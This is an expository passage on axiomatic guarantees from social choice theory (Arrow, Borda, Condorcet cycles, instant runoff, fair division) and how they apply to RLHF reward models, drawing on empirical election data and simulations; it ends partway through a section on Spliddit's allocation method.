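# When axiomatic guarantees about alignment algorithms predict what real systems do

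## What an axiomatic guarantee says

An axiomatic guarantee is a mathematical proof that a procedure has a certain property on every input of a certain kind. Most of the theory behind such proofs comes from social choice, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Economists have used such proofs to compare voting rules since Kenneth Arrow's work in 1951. In the past few years, researchers have applied the method to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The method is relevant because the standard way of training a language model to behave well also combines the judgments of many people who disagree.

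### Profiles, rules and axioms

Suppose three voters each rank three alternatives, A, B and C, from best to worst. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them B, A, C.

An *alternative* is one of the options under comparison, and the full list of rankings is a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* turns a profile into a winner, a ranking or a set of scores. The Borda rule, for example, gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Here B collects five points, A three and C one, so the rule returns the ranking B, A, C. The *domain* of a theorem is the set of profiles it is claimed to cover. Three voters who rank three alternatives can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles without ties, or 2,197 if ties are allowed.

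An *axiom* is a property that someone wants a rule to have. The word misleads people who know it from geometry. To a logician an axiom is obviously true, whereas to a social choice theorist it is "obviously desirable", as Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What’s in an axiom?*, put it. Arrow himself regarded his conditions as value judgments, so a person can reject one without making a mathematical error. Three axioms matter most for what follows:

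- Pareto optimality, or unanimity: if every voter prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y. All three voters above prefer B to C, so B must finish above C.
- Condorcet consistency: if one alternative beats every other in a majority vote between the two, the rule puts it first. Such an alternative is a *Condorcet winner*. B is one here, since it beats A by two votes to one and C by three to none.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's verdicts on all the pairs fit together into a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. Here they do, and the ranking is B, A, C.

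Now let voter 3 reverse the ballot to C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The new profile has no unanimous pair, no Condorcet winner and no majority ranking, so a rule can return any result on it without breaking any of the three axioms. Endriss and Schmidtlein use "scope" for the set of profiles that an axiom constrains. A rule may satisfy an axiom on every profile even if the profile that a real group produces is outside the axiom's scope.

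Axioms matter because sensible voting rules can disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three well-known methods return three different rankings. The Borda rule puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest majority in a cycle, puts B first. Recounting the votes can't settle which ranking is right, so the argument has to be about the properties of the rules.

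### What each kind of theorem establishes

A positive guarantee means that a rule has a given property on every profile in the domain. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) formalizes this by defining S(r, P) as 1 if the property holds for rule r at profile P and 0 otherwise. Rule r satisfies the axiom when S(r, P) = 1 for all P. The proof that the Borda rule satisfies Pareto optimality is short. A voter who prefers x to y also prefers x to everything ranked below y, and so gives x at least one point more than y. If every voter prefers x to y, x therefore finishes ahead of y. Such a proof makes it unnecessary to check the property on individual profiles in the domain, including those nobody has seen yet.

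A characterization is a theorem that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a list of axioms. The classic example is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which *The Axiomatic Approach* (Procaccia, 2021) states for two alternatives and an odd number of voters. In that setting, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike (anonymity), treats both alternatives alike (neutrality) and never makes a winner lose because it gained votes (monotonicity). To see why, suppose a rule that satisfies all three axioms elects B with two votes out of five. By neutrality, it must also elect A when A has two votes, and by monotonicity A must still win with three. But A has three votes whenever B has two, so the rule would have to elect both.

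1. Let all five voters switch sides. By neutrality A must now win, with two votes.
2. Let one of B's supporters move to A. By monotonicity A still wins, now with three votes.
3. The count is again three for A and two for B, exactly as at the start, when B won. By anonymity only the count matters, so the rule contradicts itself.

Anyone who accepts the three axioms must therefore accept majority rule.

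A negative result about a rule proves that the rule violates an axiom on at least one profile. For example, if three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then A is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda rule gives A six points and B seven. This profile proves that the Borda rule fails both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. An impossibility theorem proves that every rule violates at least one of the listed axioms on some profile.

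Arrow's theorem is the model for these. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, a finite group of people ranks more than two alternatives, and no aggregation rule meets all five of these conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings, ties included.
2. Social ordering: the output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
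3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the output.
4. Nondictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the output follows on every profile.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the output ranks x against y the same way in both.

The Borda rule breaks the fifth condition. On the cycle above (ABC, BCA, CAB), every alternative gets three points, so A and C tie. Changing only B's position in each ranking gives the profile BAC, CAB, BCA. Each voter's preference between A and C is the same as before, but C now gets three points and A gets two. The "bad profile" here is a pair of profiles, because the condition relates the rule's outputs on two inputs.

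Procaccia notes that Arrow's theorem is also a characterization. With three or more alternatives, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy both unanimity and independence. So if only one rule satisfies a set of axioms, that is not by itself a reason to use it.

### Frequency and domain

One counterexample is enough to prove that a rule violates an axiom, so a rule that breaks the axiom on one profile out of 216 gets the same classification as a rule that breaks it on 200. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, object to the usual yes-or-no classification because it does not distinguish rules that fail on large regions of the space of profiles from rules that fail only on contrived instances.

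The Condorcet cycle shows how large the gap can be. Endriss and Schmidtlein report that 94.4% of all profiles with three voters and three alternatives have a Condorcet winner, which leaves 12 of the 216 with a cycle. Those shares would match real frequencies only if real groups produced every profile equally often, an assumption that Xia notes has been heavily criticized. So the theorem gives no rate, and deriving one from the share of bad profiles requires a model of where profiles come from.

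Impossibility proofs construct the profiles they need. In the proof of Arrow's theorem that Procaccia teaches, all voters begin by ranking one alternative last, then move it to the top of their ballots one at a time. The voter whose move lifts that alternative from the bottom to the top of the collective ranking is shown to be a dictator. The proof requires every profile in that sequence to be in the domain, whether or not any electorate has ever voted that way.

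Arrow's impossibility can disappear when the domain of allowed preferences is restricted. For example, voters might care only about the temperature of a shared pot of porridge, with each liking an option less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along one common scale, pairwise majority voting always produces a ranking. If the restricted domain is still varied enough, majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. With an even number of voters, it can fail to produce a ranking. If two voters rank the options C, A, B and B, C, A, their preferences are single-peaked, but A ties with B and B ties with C while both voters prefer C to A, so there is no consistent ranking.

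Positive guarantees also depend on their theorems' assumptions. "For every profile" means every profile that meets those assumptions, so Black's result guarantees nothing for a committee whose members judge the porridge by both temperature and salt.

### Reward learning as an election

The main alignment method that these theorems address is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People called annotators see a prompt with two responses from a language model and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a numerical score r, to a large set of such comparisons. The usual assumption about how the choices arise is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

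$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most likely, which is the same as minimizing the logistic loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))}\right)$$

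A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In the last step, developers train the language model itself to produce responses that score well. The *policy* is the trained model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the training objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

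The fitting procedure is an aggregation rule because it combines annotators' conflicting preferences into one set of scores. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and these are the only two responses, the loss is smallest when A's score is about 0.85 points higher than B's, the gap at which the model predicts a 70% preference for A. With more responses, the scores must fit many such splits at once. Under idealized conditions, the procedure ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule would.

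| Voting | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Voter | Annotator |
| Alternative | Response to a prompt |
| Ballot | One annotator's comparisons between pairs of responses |
| Profile | All the annotators' comparisons |
| Aggregation rule | The procedure that fits the reward model |
| Collective ranking | Responses in order of their fitted scores |

The correspondence between elections and RLHF is loose in places. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that an election has a fixed, finite list of candidates and voters who often rank all of them, while each annotator sees a tiny sample of unlimited possible responses, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody compared. The voters can also be something other than people. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles such as helpfulness and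 harmlessness as the voters. The choice of voters affects how much Pareto optimality guarantees, because three principles may often agree on a pair of responses, whereas a large group of annotators will seldom be unanimous.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved the best-known negative result in this setting in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and require the reward to be *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of those features. They consider a broad class of convex losses that includes logistic loss, and show that any rule that picks the linear reward with the smallest such loss fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

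The counterexample uses two blocs of voters and six responses on a plane, three originals and a near-copy of each. One bloc scores a response by the sum of its two coordinates, the other by the negative of the first coordinate. One original is at the origin, and its copy is a small distance to the left and twice that distance up, so both blocs prefer the copy. But the fitted reward depends almost entirely on the first coordinate and increases with it, so the copy gets a lower score.

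Ge and colleagues conclude that prevailing RLHF practice is flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint, which is fair if "flawed" means that it lacks a guarantee. The theorem does not show that any deployed reward model has contradicted a unanimous preference, or how often one would.

Later work by Hollender and Kraiczy shows that whether an axiom holds depends heavily on the domain. Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, so a more flexible formula is not enough to guarantee it. Under suitable assumptions, Pareto optimality does hold for linear rewards if the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and the distance between the two responses is the same in every pair. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even under these conditions.

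Two theorems about the same axiom may also differ in what they require. Ge and colleagues apply pairwise majority consistency only when some linear reward can produce the majority's ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that condition. Their simplest example has three responses with a single feature, at 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can produce only two of the six strict rankings. If the majority ranks the middle response first, the rule violates the axiom as Nasipuri and colleagues define it, but not as Ge and colleagues do.

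### Questions to put to a theorem

Someone who holds such a theorem and wants to know what it implies about a working system has nine things to ask.

1. How often does the bad case arise? The *violation rate*, the share of actual or simulated cases in which the output breaks the axiom, takes a separate measurement.
2. Who can use the guarantee? A property can hold for every participant and help only those in a position to act on it.
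3. Can anyone test the assumptions? An odd number of voters is easy to verify. An assumption about preferences that nobody has elicited is not.
4. Do people choose as the model assumes? Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, lists fatigue, habit and context among the reasons why a choice may not reveal a preference.
5. Which rule is really running? Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the annotators' split votes with a single majority label before fitting, and this changes the rule.
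6. What are the alternatives? They could be the few responses on an annotator's screen, all possible responses, or, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, probability distributions over responses.
7. What do the data contain? Ge and colleagues take complete rankings as input for simplicity, while typical RLHF datasets hold scattered pairwise comparisons.
8. What do participants gain by misreporting? A rule receives reported preferences, and a guarantee about reports carries over to real preferences only if people have reason to be honest.
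9. What happens after the guaranteed step? A reward model can satisfy an axiom while the policy that developers train on it does not.

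## How often voting rules break their axioms in practice

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker treated Arrow's impossibility theorem as a forecast about elections, arguing that they cannot reveal what the people want. Researchers have since collected enough real ballots to test that forecast.

### Riker's forecast

*Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) reconstructs Riker's argument. In a Condorcet cycle, every option loses to some other option, so majority voting has no stable result. A rule can still pick a winner, but other reasonable rules will pick different winners from the same preferences, and nothing in the preferences settles which rule is right. Riker thought politics generally takes this form, and concluded that all election results are arbitrary. By this he meant that they cannot reflect the true structure of voters' preferences,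 not that they are random. He added that politicians can steer results through the agenda, and voters can steer them by voting insincerely, so nobody can tell whether a result matches sincere preferences. He still expected elections to let voters remove bad officials, but nothing more.

Arrow's theorem proves that troublesome profiles exist, but it doesn't support the word "generally". Riker supported that with historical examples, the most famous being Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860. As Mackie recounts in *Unmanipulating the manipulation* (online 2009), Riker estimated how the population ranked the four candidates, and his estimates contained a cycle among the top three.

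That account is a chapter of *Democracy Defended* (2003), in which the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined every serious published example of a cycle and judged almost all of them erroneous. He argues that in the 1860 election, pairwise comparison and the Borda rule would both have put Stephen Douglas first, ahead of Lincoln. Riker had also found a cycle in the congressional votes on the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to keep slavery out of territory taken from Mexico. Mackie argues that Riker misread the voting record, which shows no cycle when read correctly.

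Not everyone accepted Mackie's tone or conclusion. Hinich (2005), in a review also titled *Democracy Defended*, called his treatment of the literature "excessively argumentative". Dowding thinks the case studies are the best part of the book, but notes that Mackie left out a well-documented case in which two researchers manipulated a flying club's choice of aircraft by designing the agenda. He also offers a better defence of Riker, which is that ballots list only a few candidates, and this by itself makes cycles rarer, whereas Arrow's theorem is about rankings of every possible state of society. Even if no cycle ever appeared, there would still be no single correct way to turn such rankings into a popular will.

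This defence works for a claim about what "the will of the people" can mean, because that claim doesn't depend on how often cycles occur. But it can't support the prediction that election results are generally unstable, which does depend on how often they occur.

### How often majorities cycle

The simplest model of where profiles come from is *impartial culture*, in which each voter picks one of the possible rankings at random. With three alternatives and a very large electorate, the three majority margins (A over B, B over C, C over A) follow bell curves. Each pair of margins has a correlation of −1/3, because only a third of the voters who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. A cycle occurs when all three margins have the same sign, which has probability

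$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 0.0877$$

The model predicts cycles in 8.77% of large elections with three alternatives, up from 5.6% with three voters. The rate rises further with more alternatives.

For decades there was little data to compare this with, since most elections record only first choices. Between 1955 and 2010, 47 studies covered just 265 elections. Van Deemen (2014) reviewed the literature in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and called the matter "still unsettled". Regenwetter and colleagues (2002) followed an earlier recommendation of his by using preference distributions modelled on real surveys instead of theoretical ones.

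The largest survey-based count of Condorcet cycles so far is by Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*. They used post-election surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries and converted about 424,000 respondents' ratings of parties or candidates, given on an 11-point scale, into rankings. A cycle prevented there being a Condorcet winner in one election, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Cycles can also occur lower in the ranking, so they checked every set of three alternatives. They found five cycles among 8,099 sets, compared with about 710 expected at the impartial-culture rate.

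Their explanation is that voters' preferences follow ideology. Strict single-peakedness, which would rule out cycles, never occurs in a large electorate, because almost every possible ranking has at least one supporter. But to avoid cycles, it is enough that voters seldom rank the middle party of three last. In the 2017 Dutch election, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked the centrist party D66 below both of its main rivals.

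Cycles occur in practice. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll about whom Danes wanted as prime minister. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, found another in actual ballots, the only one among more than 200 American elections. Head to head, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by about 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19.

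The evidence better supports Riker's other premise, that the choice of rule affects the winner. Barbaro and Kurella find that the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner in 93.4% of cases. But the Condorcet winner came first in the actual vote in only 61% of parliamentary elections under proportional representation, and in 79% of presidential elections. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, Vicente Fox got the most votes, although according to the survey data he would have lost to every rival one against one. Rules that count only first choices often fail to elect the Condorcet winner, even when there is no cycle.

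### Ranked-choice elections

Instant runoff, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, violates many axioms, and its ballots record enough to reveal when. The election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives in August 2022 is a good case to work through. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates:

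| Ranking on the ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| Begich, Palin, Peltola | 27,070 |
| Begich, Peltola, Palin | 15,478 |
| Begich only | 11,262 |
| Palin, Begich, Peltola | 34,078 |
| Palin, Peltola, Begich | 3,659 |
| Palin only | 21,237 |
| Peltola, Begich, Palin | 47,407 |
| Peltola, Palin, Begich | 4,647 |
| Peltola only | 23,733 |

Nick Begich has 53,810 first-choice votes, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Mary Peltola 75,787. Instant runoff eliminates Begich. Of his ballots, 27,070 move to Palin and 15,478 to Peltola, who wins by 91,265 to 86,044.

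Begich beats both other candidates in pairwise comparisons, so he is the Condorcet winner, but the rule eliminated him first. He beats Palin by 101,217 to 63,621, with the support of everyone who put him first and the 47,407 who ranked Peltola, Begich, Palin. He beats Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446, with his own first choices and 34,078 of Palin's supporters. (Graham-Squire and McCune's text gives Begich 93,052, which their table does not support.) The count against Peltola treats the 21,237 people who ranked only Palin as indifferent between Begich and Peltola. About 70% of them would have had to prefer Peltola for her to beat him.

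The rule also fails other axioms on the same ballots. Begich would have won if Palin had not run, so Palin was a spoiler. If 6,000 of the Palin-only voters had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated first and Peltola would have lost to Begich, despite her extra first-choice votes. If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed home, Begich would have won, and they preferred him to Peltola, the actual winner.

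Graham-Squire and McCune searched for such cases in 182 American elections where no candidate had a majority of first choices. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023) did the same for 1,079 Scottish contests in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*. Scotland uses the single transferable vote, which works like instant runoff but usually fills three or four seats. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and the votes above the quota pass to the next choices on those ballots.

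| Failure | US, 182 elections | Scotland, 1,079 elections |
|---|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner loses | 2 (1.1%) | no count |
| Removing losing candidates changes the winner | 3 (1.6%) | no count |
| A winner would lose with more support | 3 (1.6%) | 23 (2.1%) |
| A loser would win with less support | 2 (1.1%) | 17 (1.6%) |
| Some voters would do better to stay at home | 1 (0.5%) | 39 (3.6%) |
| Some voters would do better to rank a compromise candidate first | 7 (3.8%) | no count |
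| A candidate would lose a seat if there were more seats | does not apply | 9 (0.9% of 1,049 multi-seat contests) |
| The winner's final total is below half of all ballots | 95 (52.2%) | no count |

Excluding the last row, only eight American elections had any failure. In Scotland, 62 elections did, or 5.7%. The smallest margin was in a Shetland ward in 2017, where one voter ranked Valente second and Westlake fifth. Westlake won the last seat, but Valente would have won it if that person had not voted.

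The Condorcet figure leaves out the Minneapolis election, which had no Condorcet winner. If the other 181 elections were a random sample, two failures would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 4%. The figures for gaining support, losing support and staying at home are minimums, because the program that searches for ballots producing these failures may miss some. The US data also exclude at least 100 contests with a first-round majority, in which none of these failures can occur, so including them would lower the failure rates.

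The common failure, in the last row, happens because many voters rank only some of the candidates, and their ballots drop out before the final round. Some cities also limit how many candidates a voter may rank. Where that limit prevented a full ranking, 57 of 72 winners fell short of half, compared with 38 of 110 elsewhere. This failure has little to do with the axioms theorists usually discuss, so someone who judged instant runoff by the axioms it violates would have worried about Condorcet failures and overlooked the design of the ballot.

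### Measuring a violation rate

Election archives cover only the rules that governments use. To compare other rules, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, simulated elections and computed an *axiom violation rate*. For a rule F, a set of profiles 𝒫 and a set of axioms 𝒜, they let A(P, F(P)) equal 1 if the rule's output on profile P breaks axiom A, and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is the average:

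$$\mathrm{AVR}(F, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|\,|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{P \in \mathcal{P}} A(P, F(P))$$

A rule scores 0.1 whether it breaks one of ten axioms on every profile or all ten on a tenth of the profiles. The formula only works for axioms that can be checked using a single profile and the rule's output, so it can't measure violations of Arrow's independence condition, which compares two profiles.

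Caiata and colleagues simulated elections in which 50 voters rank five, six or seven alternatives and a rule picks a committee of fixed size. They drew 25,000 profiles from each of 16 distributions, plus a mixture of them all, and checked 13 axioms. Some axioms concern popular individuals, such as a version of Condorcet consistency for committees, and others concern fair representation. For instance, *justified representation* requires that if a group is large enough to deserve one seat and its members all approve of a common alternative, at least one of them approves of someone on the committee. *Extended justified representation* is a similar requirement for groups that deserve several seats.

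Two of the rules, proportional approval voting (PAV) and the Method of Equal Shares, guarantee both properties. PAV gives a committee 1 point for the first member a voter approves of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and picks the committee with the highest total across all voters. The Method of Equal Shares gives voters equal budgets to spend on candidates they approve of. The k-Borda rule, which elects the k alternatives with the highest Borda scores, has no such guarantee. The table gives results for seven alternatives, averaged over distributions and committee sizes. The last column gives the mean without the Condorcet axiom.

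| Rule | Mean, 13 axioms | Condorcet axiom | Extended justified representation | Mean, other 12 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | .021 | .125 | under .0005 | .013 |
| PAV | .043 | .308 | 0 | .021 |
| Single transferable vote | .048 | .442 | under .0005 | .016 |
| Equal Shares | .049 | .351 | 0 | .023 |
| Random committee | .237 | .845 | .125 | .186 |

The k-Borda rule almost never breaks the representation axioms that PAV and Equal Shares guarantee, and it has the lowest mean of the rules in the table. On these profiles, the guarantee adds almost no measurable benefit. It is still useful because it also covers electorates unlike any of the 16 distributions, including one in which a cohesive minority would otherwise get no seats.

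The ranking of the rules depends on how much weight each axiom gets. The formula counts all 13 axioms equally, and the Condorcet axiom alone makes up more than half of PAV's total. Without that axiom, the single transferable vote moves ahead of PAV. k-Borda also has an advantage in the comparison because it uses whole rankings, while PAV and Equal Shares use only which alternatives are in each voter's top k.

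The distribution of preferences matters at least as much. Most rules break more axioms when voters' preferences are highly structured than when voters rank at random, which is the opposite of the pattern for cycles. Voters who rank at random rarely agree enough for an axiom to constrain the outcome. Results differ even between two standard ways of generating single-peaked preferences. Many rules often violate *local stability* under one, but these violations disappear under the other. Local stability rules out a committee if a group of voters large enough for a seat all prefer the same candidate outside the committee to every member.

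### Adding noise to the worst case

Smoothed analysis is a way to prove how often a voting rule breaks an axiom. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented it to explain why an algorithm that is very slow in the worst case runs fast in practice, and Lirong Xia applied it to voting in 2020. An adversary first chooses the worst profile of voters' rankings it can. Random noise then alters each ranking slightly and independently. If the axiom then holds with high probability whatever profile the adversary chose, the profiles that violate it must be isolated.

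Whether noise helps depends on the axiom, as Flanigan and colleagues explain geometrically. They represent each profile as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters who hold each ranking. Some failures occur only near ties, which are the boundaries where the winner changes. Failures of participation, the requirement that nobody gains by staying at home, are of this kind. With n voters, noise spreads a vote margin over a range of about √n votes, so the chance of ending within a few votes of a tie shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Xia (2021) proves in *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* that the likelihood of participation violations falls at that rate for a wide range of rules, so quadrupling the number of voters roughly halves the risk.

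Other failures occur across whole regions of similar profiles. The earlier five-voter profile, on which the Borda rule does not elect the Condorcet winner, belongs to such a region. In a large electorate with the same split, 60% ranking A, B, C and 40% ranking B, C, A, a little noise changes neither the Condorcet winner nor the Borda winner, and the failure becomes more certain as the electorate grows. Flanigan and colleagues show that, for all the rules they study, noise never restores Condorcet consistency or independence of irrelevant alternatives to a rule that violates it in the worst case. They also find that Arrow's impossibility disappears under noise with high probability, but for a trivial reason related to how the theorem defines a dictator.

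Earlier bounds for the positive results assume that noise can turn any ranking into any other with at least some minimum probability p, and they grow in proportion to 1/p^(3/2). Realistic noise swaps neighbouring alternatives and hardly ever reverses a whole ranking. In the standard *Mallows model*, a ranking that differs from the original on d pairs has a probability proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1. With five alternatives, a full reversal changes ten pairs, so if φ is 0.1, p is below one in ten billion and the bound grows by a factor of about 10^15. Flanigan and colleagues therefore prove separate bounds for this model. For two of the axioms that hold under noise, the Borda rule and plurality voting need only moderately many voters. Veto, under which the alternative with the fewest last places wins, may need a number that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives.

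Smoothed analysis also assumes an adversary. It shows that Condorcet failures can persist despite noise for some distributions of voter preferences, but not whether real electorates ever have those distributions. In the American data, the Condorcet winner lost about 1% of the time.

### When the rare failures happen

Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that these failures are of little practical concern, except for winners without a majority. They concede that a rare failure can do great damage if it occurs in a close and bitter election. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, the Condorcet winner lost under instant runoff, and the city then repealed the method.

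Under instant runoff, monotonicity failures, in which extra support makes a winner lose, are more common in close elections. In a three-candidate race, extra votes can hurt the winner only by changing who is eliminated first, which requires each candidate to have more than a quarter and less than half of the first choices. McCune and Graham-Squire cite a study, mostly of Californian elections, that found one such failure among 135 instant-runoff elections. The rate was one in 37 among elections that went to a second round and one in 13 among competitive three-candidate races. They also review estimates of 33% in extremely close elections and up to 51% in a model where three candidates are virtually tied. An official deciding whether to adopt instant runoff should consider these conditional rates as well as the overall one.

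Cycles don't follow this pattern. The closest three-way contest in Barbaro and Kurella's data is the Dutch election of 2017. Among 938 respondents, the conservative VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 8, and D66 led the VVD by 15. Despite these narrow margins, the existence of a Condorcet winner held up when Barbaro and Kurella resampled the respondents. A cycle could arise if GroenLinks overtook D66 while the other two leads held, or if both of those leads reversed while D66 stayed ahead of GroenLinks. Barbaro and Kurella examine the second case. The only strict ranking that helps reverse both leads is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, and just 50 respondents held it. Adding respondents with other views mostly strengthens one majority while weakening another.

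It also matters how bad the wrong winner is. Ties aside, instant runoff never elects a candidate who would lose to every rival head-to-head. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) tried other definitions of the weakest candidate, such as the candidate with the lowest Borda score. In most of their models of three-candidate elections, the weakest candidate won at most 5% of the time, and won more often only in extremely polarized electorates.

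A theorem that a rule violates an axiom should therefore be accompanied by the rate of violations on a stated distribution of profiles. The rate should be given for a named axiom, since an average can hide the one that matters, and it should be clear whether it covers all cases or only close ones. It should also be measured on cases like those in which the rule will be used. The low rates in this section come from people choosing among a few parties or candidates, mostly along ideological lines. We can't assume that cycles are equally rare among a language model's responses, or that a reward model violates axioms as rarely as an election does.

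## Fairness guarantees in working allocation systems

Fair division studies how to split goods, rooms, chores or costs among people who value them differently. Procaccia, in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions* (2019), calls it a success story for the axiomatic approach and says the approach falls short in voting. But *Fast and Fair* describes fair division as still mostly theoretical and names two websites as notable exceptions: Spliddit, which divides rent, goods and taxi fares, and Kajibuntan, which divides chores between couples. Some business schools and a few cities also use rules with fairness proofs. Because these systems have real users, researchers can ask what people gained from the proofs.

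### Envy-freeness and its relaxation

An allocation is *envy-free* if each person values their own share at least as much as anyone else's. Each person judges all the shares by their own values, so nobody has to compare one person's happiness with another's. If two heirs both want the only painting, whoever goes without it will envy the other. No rule can therefore guarantee envy-freeness for indivisible goods without money to compensate the loser.

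*Envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1) is a weaker requirement. One person may envy another, but the envy must disappear if we ignore some single good in the other's bundle. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, taking turns achieves this. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo pick in that order until nothing is left. Cleo makes each pick before Ana's next one, so she likes each of her goods at least as much as the one Ana takes next. Cleo therefore doesn't envy Ana if we ignore Ana's first pick. Procaccia credits Lipton and colleagues with a proof that an EF1 allocation exists even when values don't add up in this way.

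Taking turns can waste value, because everyone gets almost the same number of goods even if one person would gladly swap a single good for several others. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, therefore looked for a rule that also satisfies Pareto optimality. In fair division this means that no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Their rule, *maximum Nash welfare*, picks the allocation with the largest product of utilities:

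$$\prod_i v_i(A_i)$$

Here v_i(A_i) is the value that person i places on their own bundle. In *Reverting to Simplicity in Social Choice*, Shah explains why maximizing the product of these values suits dividing goods without money. If one person doubles all their values, the product doubles for every allocation, so the chosen allocation stays the same.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this rule always satisfies both EF1 and Pareto optimality if values are additive. Pareto optimality follows immediately when everyone can get something of value, because making one person better off without making anyone else worse off would raise the product. For EF1, suppose person i would still envy person j whichever single good in j's bundle we ignored.

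1. Among j's goods that i values, take the good g that costs j the least per unit of value to i. Its ratio v_j(g)/v_i(g) can't exceed the ratio for the whole bundle, v_j(A_j)/v_i(A_j).
2. Since i would still envy j without g, we have v_i(A_i) + v_i(g) < v_i(A_j).
3. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

$$v_j(g)\,[v_i(A_i)+v_i(g)] < v_i(g)\,v_j(A_j)$$

This is exactly the condition under which moving g from j to i would raise the product. But the product is already as large as possible, so the envy can't exist. A separate argument covers cases where someone must get nothing of value.

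The proof assumes that values are additive, meaning that a set of goods is worth the sum of its items' values. If goods can complement each other, as a table and its chairs do, some problems have no allocation that satisfies both properties. On Spliddit, each user divides 1,000 points among the individual goods, so users can't report that some are worth more together. The guarantee therefore always holds for the points users enter, but it holds for their real values only if those are additive.

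### What Spliddit's users received

Spliddit launched in November 2014, promising "provably fair solutions". Its first method for dividing goods looked for an envy-free allocation and, if there was none, fell back on weaker guarantees. In January 2016 a user who was dividing furniture with three brothers reported an odd result from the demo. He had entered three people and five goods that everyone valued at 200 points each, and one person got three goods while the others got one each.

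The result met the fallback guarantee, the *maximin share*. This is the most that a person could secure by sorting the goods into as many bundles as there are people and then receiving the worst bundle. With five equal goods and three bundles, the worst bundle holds one good at most, so 200 points was enough. The total value is 1,000 points under any split, so the old method had no reason to prefer a more even one. Maximum Nash welfare does:

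| Split of the five goods | Sum of utilities | Product of utilities | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 24 million | no |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1,000 | 32 million | yes |

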